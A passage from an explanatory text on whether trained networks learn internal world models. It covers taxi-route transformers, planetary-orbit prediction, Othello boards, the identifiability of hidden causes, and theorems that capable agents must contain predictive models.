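The missing structure left the network trained on shortest routes poor at handling detours. When the team forced a random detour at only 1 per cent of turns, that network's share of valid journeys fell from 99 to 69 per cent. The network trained on random routes did much better, perhaps because its training included far more unusual situations. Language models showed a similar gap between performance and structure in another test. GPT-4 worked out where three people were sitting in every puzzle that gave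 enough clues, but it scored only 0.21 for compression because it often treated equivalent sets of clues differently.

### The right map, the wrong junction

A taxi network could produce a bad route because its internal map is wrong or because it loses track of its position on an accurate map. To find out which, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, counted how many junctions they could identify from a network's internal activity with at least 90 per cent accuracy. They also tested how often each network completed its journey when detours repeatedly forced it to take the turn it rated least likely.

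| Training routes | Junctions identified | Journeys completed despite detours | Compression score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 12.7% | 0.0% | 0.10 |
| Shortest, with variations | 17.1% | 0.2% | 0.05 |
| Random | 99.6% | 63.1% | 0.52 |

The network trained on random routes had learned the junctions almost perfectly, and it used them to choose turns. When Beckmann and colleagues edited its activity to move the taxi's recorded position to a different junction, it usually chose the turn that would have been right from there. The network also tracked the direction of the destination. When they removed this information, the taxi still made legal turns but had difficulty reaching distant places.

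The errors arose because the network stored thousands of junctions in overlapping patterns of activity. On long journeys, when the destination was still far away, the signal for the current junction became weak, and the pattern for another junction could become stronger than it. The network then chose a turn that was legal at the other junction but not at the current one. When the team strengthened the correct signal, the share of journeys without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69.

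This is good evidence that many of this network's errors came from misusing a good map. It doesn't apply to the other two networks, in which Beckmann and colleagues could find few of the junctions. Even the best network represented streets less clearly than junctions. When the team activated the pattern for one junction and supplied a turn, the pattern for the correct next junction responded most strongly for about 77 per cent of streets, so some of the remaining errors may reflect gaps in the map.

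The best network's map also shows why we need to say which relation should match. The patterns for two junctions were most alike when the junctions allowed the same turns, and distance on the ground had a weaker effect. Similarity in the network was therefore a poor match for nearness in Manhattan, but the information about nearness was there, because a probe could recover each junction's latitude and longitude quite accurately. Grouping junctions by turns was also useful, because a network that confused two junctions with the same turns would still make a legal move.

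### Orbits without forces

In a second study, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network to predict the positions of planets in 10 million simulated sequences. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means that they account for all the variation. The researchers then asked whether it had also learned the law that produced the orbits. In Newton's law, the force F between a planet and its sun depends on their masses, m₁ and m₂, and on the distance r between them:

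F ∝ m₁m₂/r².

Researchers trained the network further to predict forces, then searched for the formula that best described its predictions. They found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and did not depend on distance. For a comparison system that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the search produced Newton's law every time.

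The same study tested networks trained on the board game Othello. After further training to reconstruct the board, the networks often got pieces wrong, but the incorrect board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. The networks had learned part of the game's structure, roughly the part needed to predict a legal move.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure with planets partly to how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each with its own code. At the start of training, the network's representations of neighbouring intervals were no more alike than those of distant ones, and even after training it had only a rough map of space. Liu and colleagues supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that the network learned to correct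 small errors before they grew.

Next they varied how much of the past the network could use. A network given only the last two positions represented forces almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.999. A network given 100 positions represented the size and shape of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly (0.998) but forces less well (about 0.9). The first resembles Newton's method of calculating the next step from the forces acting now, while the second resembles the work of Johannes Kepler, who described the orbits as ellipses before anyone could explain them. Shepard thought human vision had similarly absorbed the geometry of space but not Newton's mechanics.

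The network that fitted ellipses also made better predictions, because it was less sensitive to noise. Someone who judged the networks by accuracy alone would have chosen the one that represented forces less well. The simulated orbits were ellipses, so that network had learned nothing false, but its structure would be less useful if a passing star pulled a planet off course.

The reply answers only part of the original criticism. Liu and colleagues used a simpler set of orbits, and their probes showed that information about forces was present in the network. Vafa and colleagues had asked whether a network would rely on such information when it learned a new task. A network could contain this information without relying on it, just as the taxi network could have a good map and still fail to track its location.

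### When data can reveal hidden causes

The ellipses and the forces are two different hidden structures that fit the same recordings. Statisticians call a hidden structure *identifiable* if every model that obeys certain assumptions and fits unlimited data perfectly has the same hidden structure. Most guarantees of identifiability allow for harmless differences. For example, no set of readings could show whether the hidden temperature behind them is "really" in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

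Suppose two hidden causes, a and b, are each set to +1 or −1 by separate fair coin tosses, and we observe only weighted sums of them. In a rival model, the causes are c = a + b and d = a − b. We can calculate a and b from c and d, so the rival model can reproduce every observation. But whenever c is 2, d must be 0, so c and d are not independent. If we assume that the true causes are independent, we can reject the rival model.

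If a and b are still independent but follow bell curves of equal width, then a + b and a − b are independent too. A model with a and b as the causes and a model with a + b and a − b as the causes both fit the data and satisfy the independence assumption, so more data cannot show which is right. Recovering causes from their weighted sums therefore requires an assumption about the shape of the causes' distributions. Even with the coins, we could not tell which cause to list first, which of its values to call positive, or what units to use. When the causes combine in more complicated ways than weighted sums, independence is no longer enough to guarantee that we can recover them, and we need further assumptions, such as how the causes change over time.

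The kind of match a guarantee supports depends on which differences it permits. If it permits any stretching that keeps values in order, it supports the claim that a network has learned the order of some hidden quantity, but not the claim that the network represents equal steps in that quantity as equal. Ratings of the three bowls of water had the same limitation. A real network, trained on limited data, also may not reach the perfect fit that the guarantee assumes.

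### What a capable agent has to contain

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent which can achieve a wide enough range of goals must contain a predictive model of its environment, regardless of how it was built or trained. The result resembles the argument that animals with many tasks tend to evolve more accurate perception, but that argument is based on simulation rather than proof.

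The proof shows how to extract the model from the agent's choices. Suppose a door opens on 30 per cent of pushes. We give the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways, and its first move commits it to one of them. Either way, it pushes the door ten times. The first way succeeds if the door opens at most twice, and the second succeeds if it opens more than twice. The second is more likely to succeed (62 per cent), so a good agent chooses it. If we change "twice" to "three times", the first becomes more likely to succeed (65 per cent), and the agent switches. From the switch between two and three, we can infer that the door opens about 30 per cent of the time. By repeating this for every action in every situation, we can reconstruct how the whole environment behaves.

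The accuracy depends on how good the agent is. Let P be the true probability that an action leads to a certain result, n the greatest number of steps in the goals the agent can handle, and δ its failure rate compared with the best possible agent. Then the error in the reconstructed probability is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error for an event with probability 0.5 is at most about 0.07. For an event with probability 0.01, the limit is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself. The agent could therefore treat something that happens once in a hundred attempts as if it never happened.

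Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that pursues only immediate results need not have a model at all. Besides rare events, a model may omit which of two features of the environment causes the other, if the two change together. The theorem doesn't show that the agent uses its model to plan. It also doesn't show how the agent stores the model, so similar situations could have quite different internal states.

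The original theorem assumes that the agent can observe the complete state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that see only part of the environment and sometimes act at random. The result holds even if every situation looks the same to the agent, because the goals concern the real situation, whether or not the agent can tell that it has achieved them. To choose well between two such goals, the agent must have information about how the hidden environment works.

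Cifuentes points out that an agent can be perfect without knowing the underlying world if its goals concern only what it observes. An agent whose goal is to make a picture of a bakery appear on its screen has to know which actions change the screen, but it doesn't need to know whether there is a bakery.
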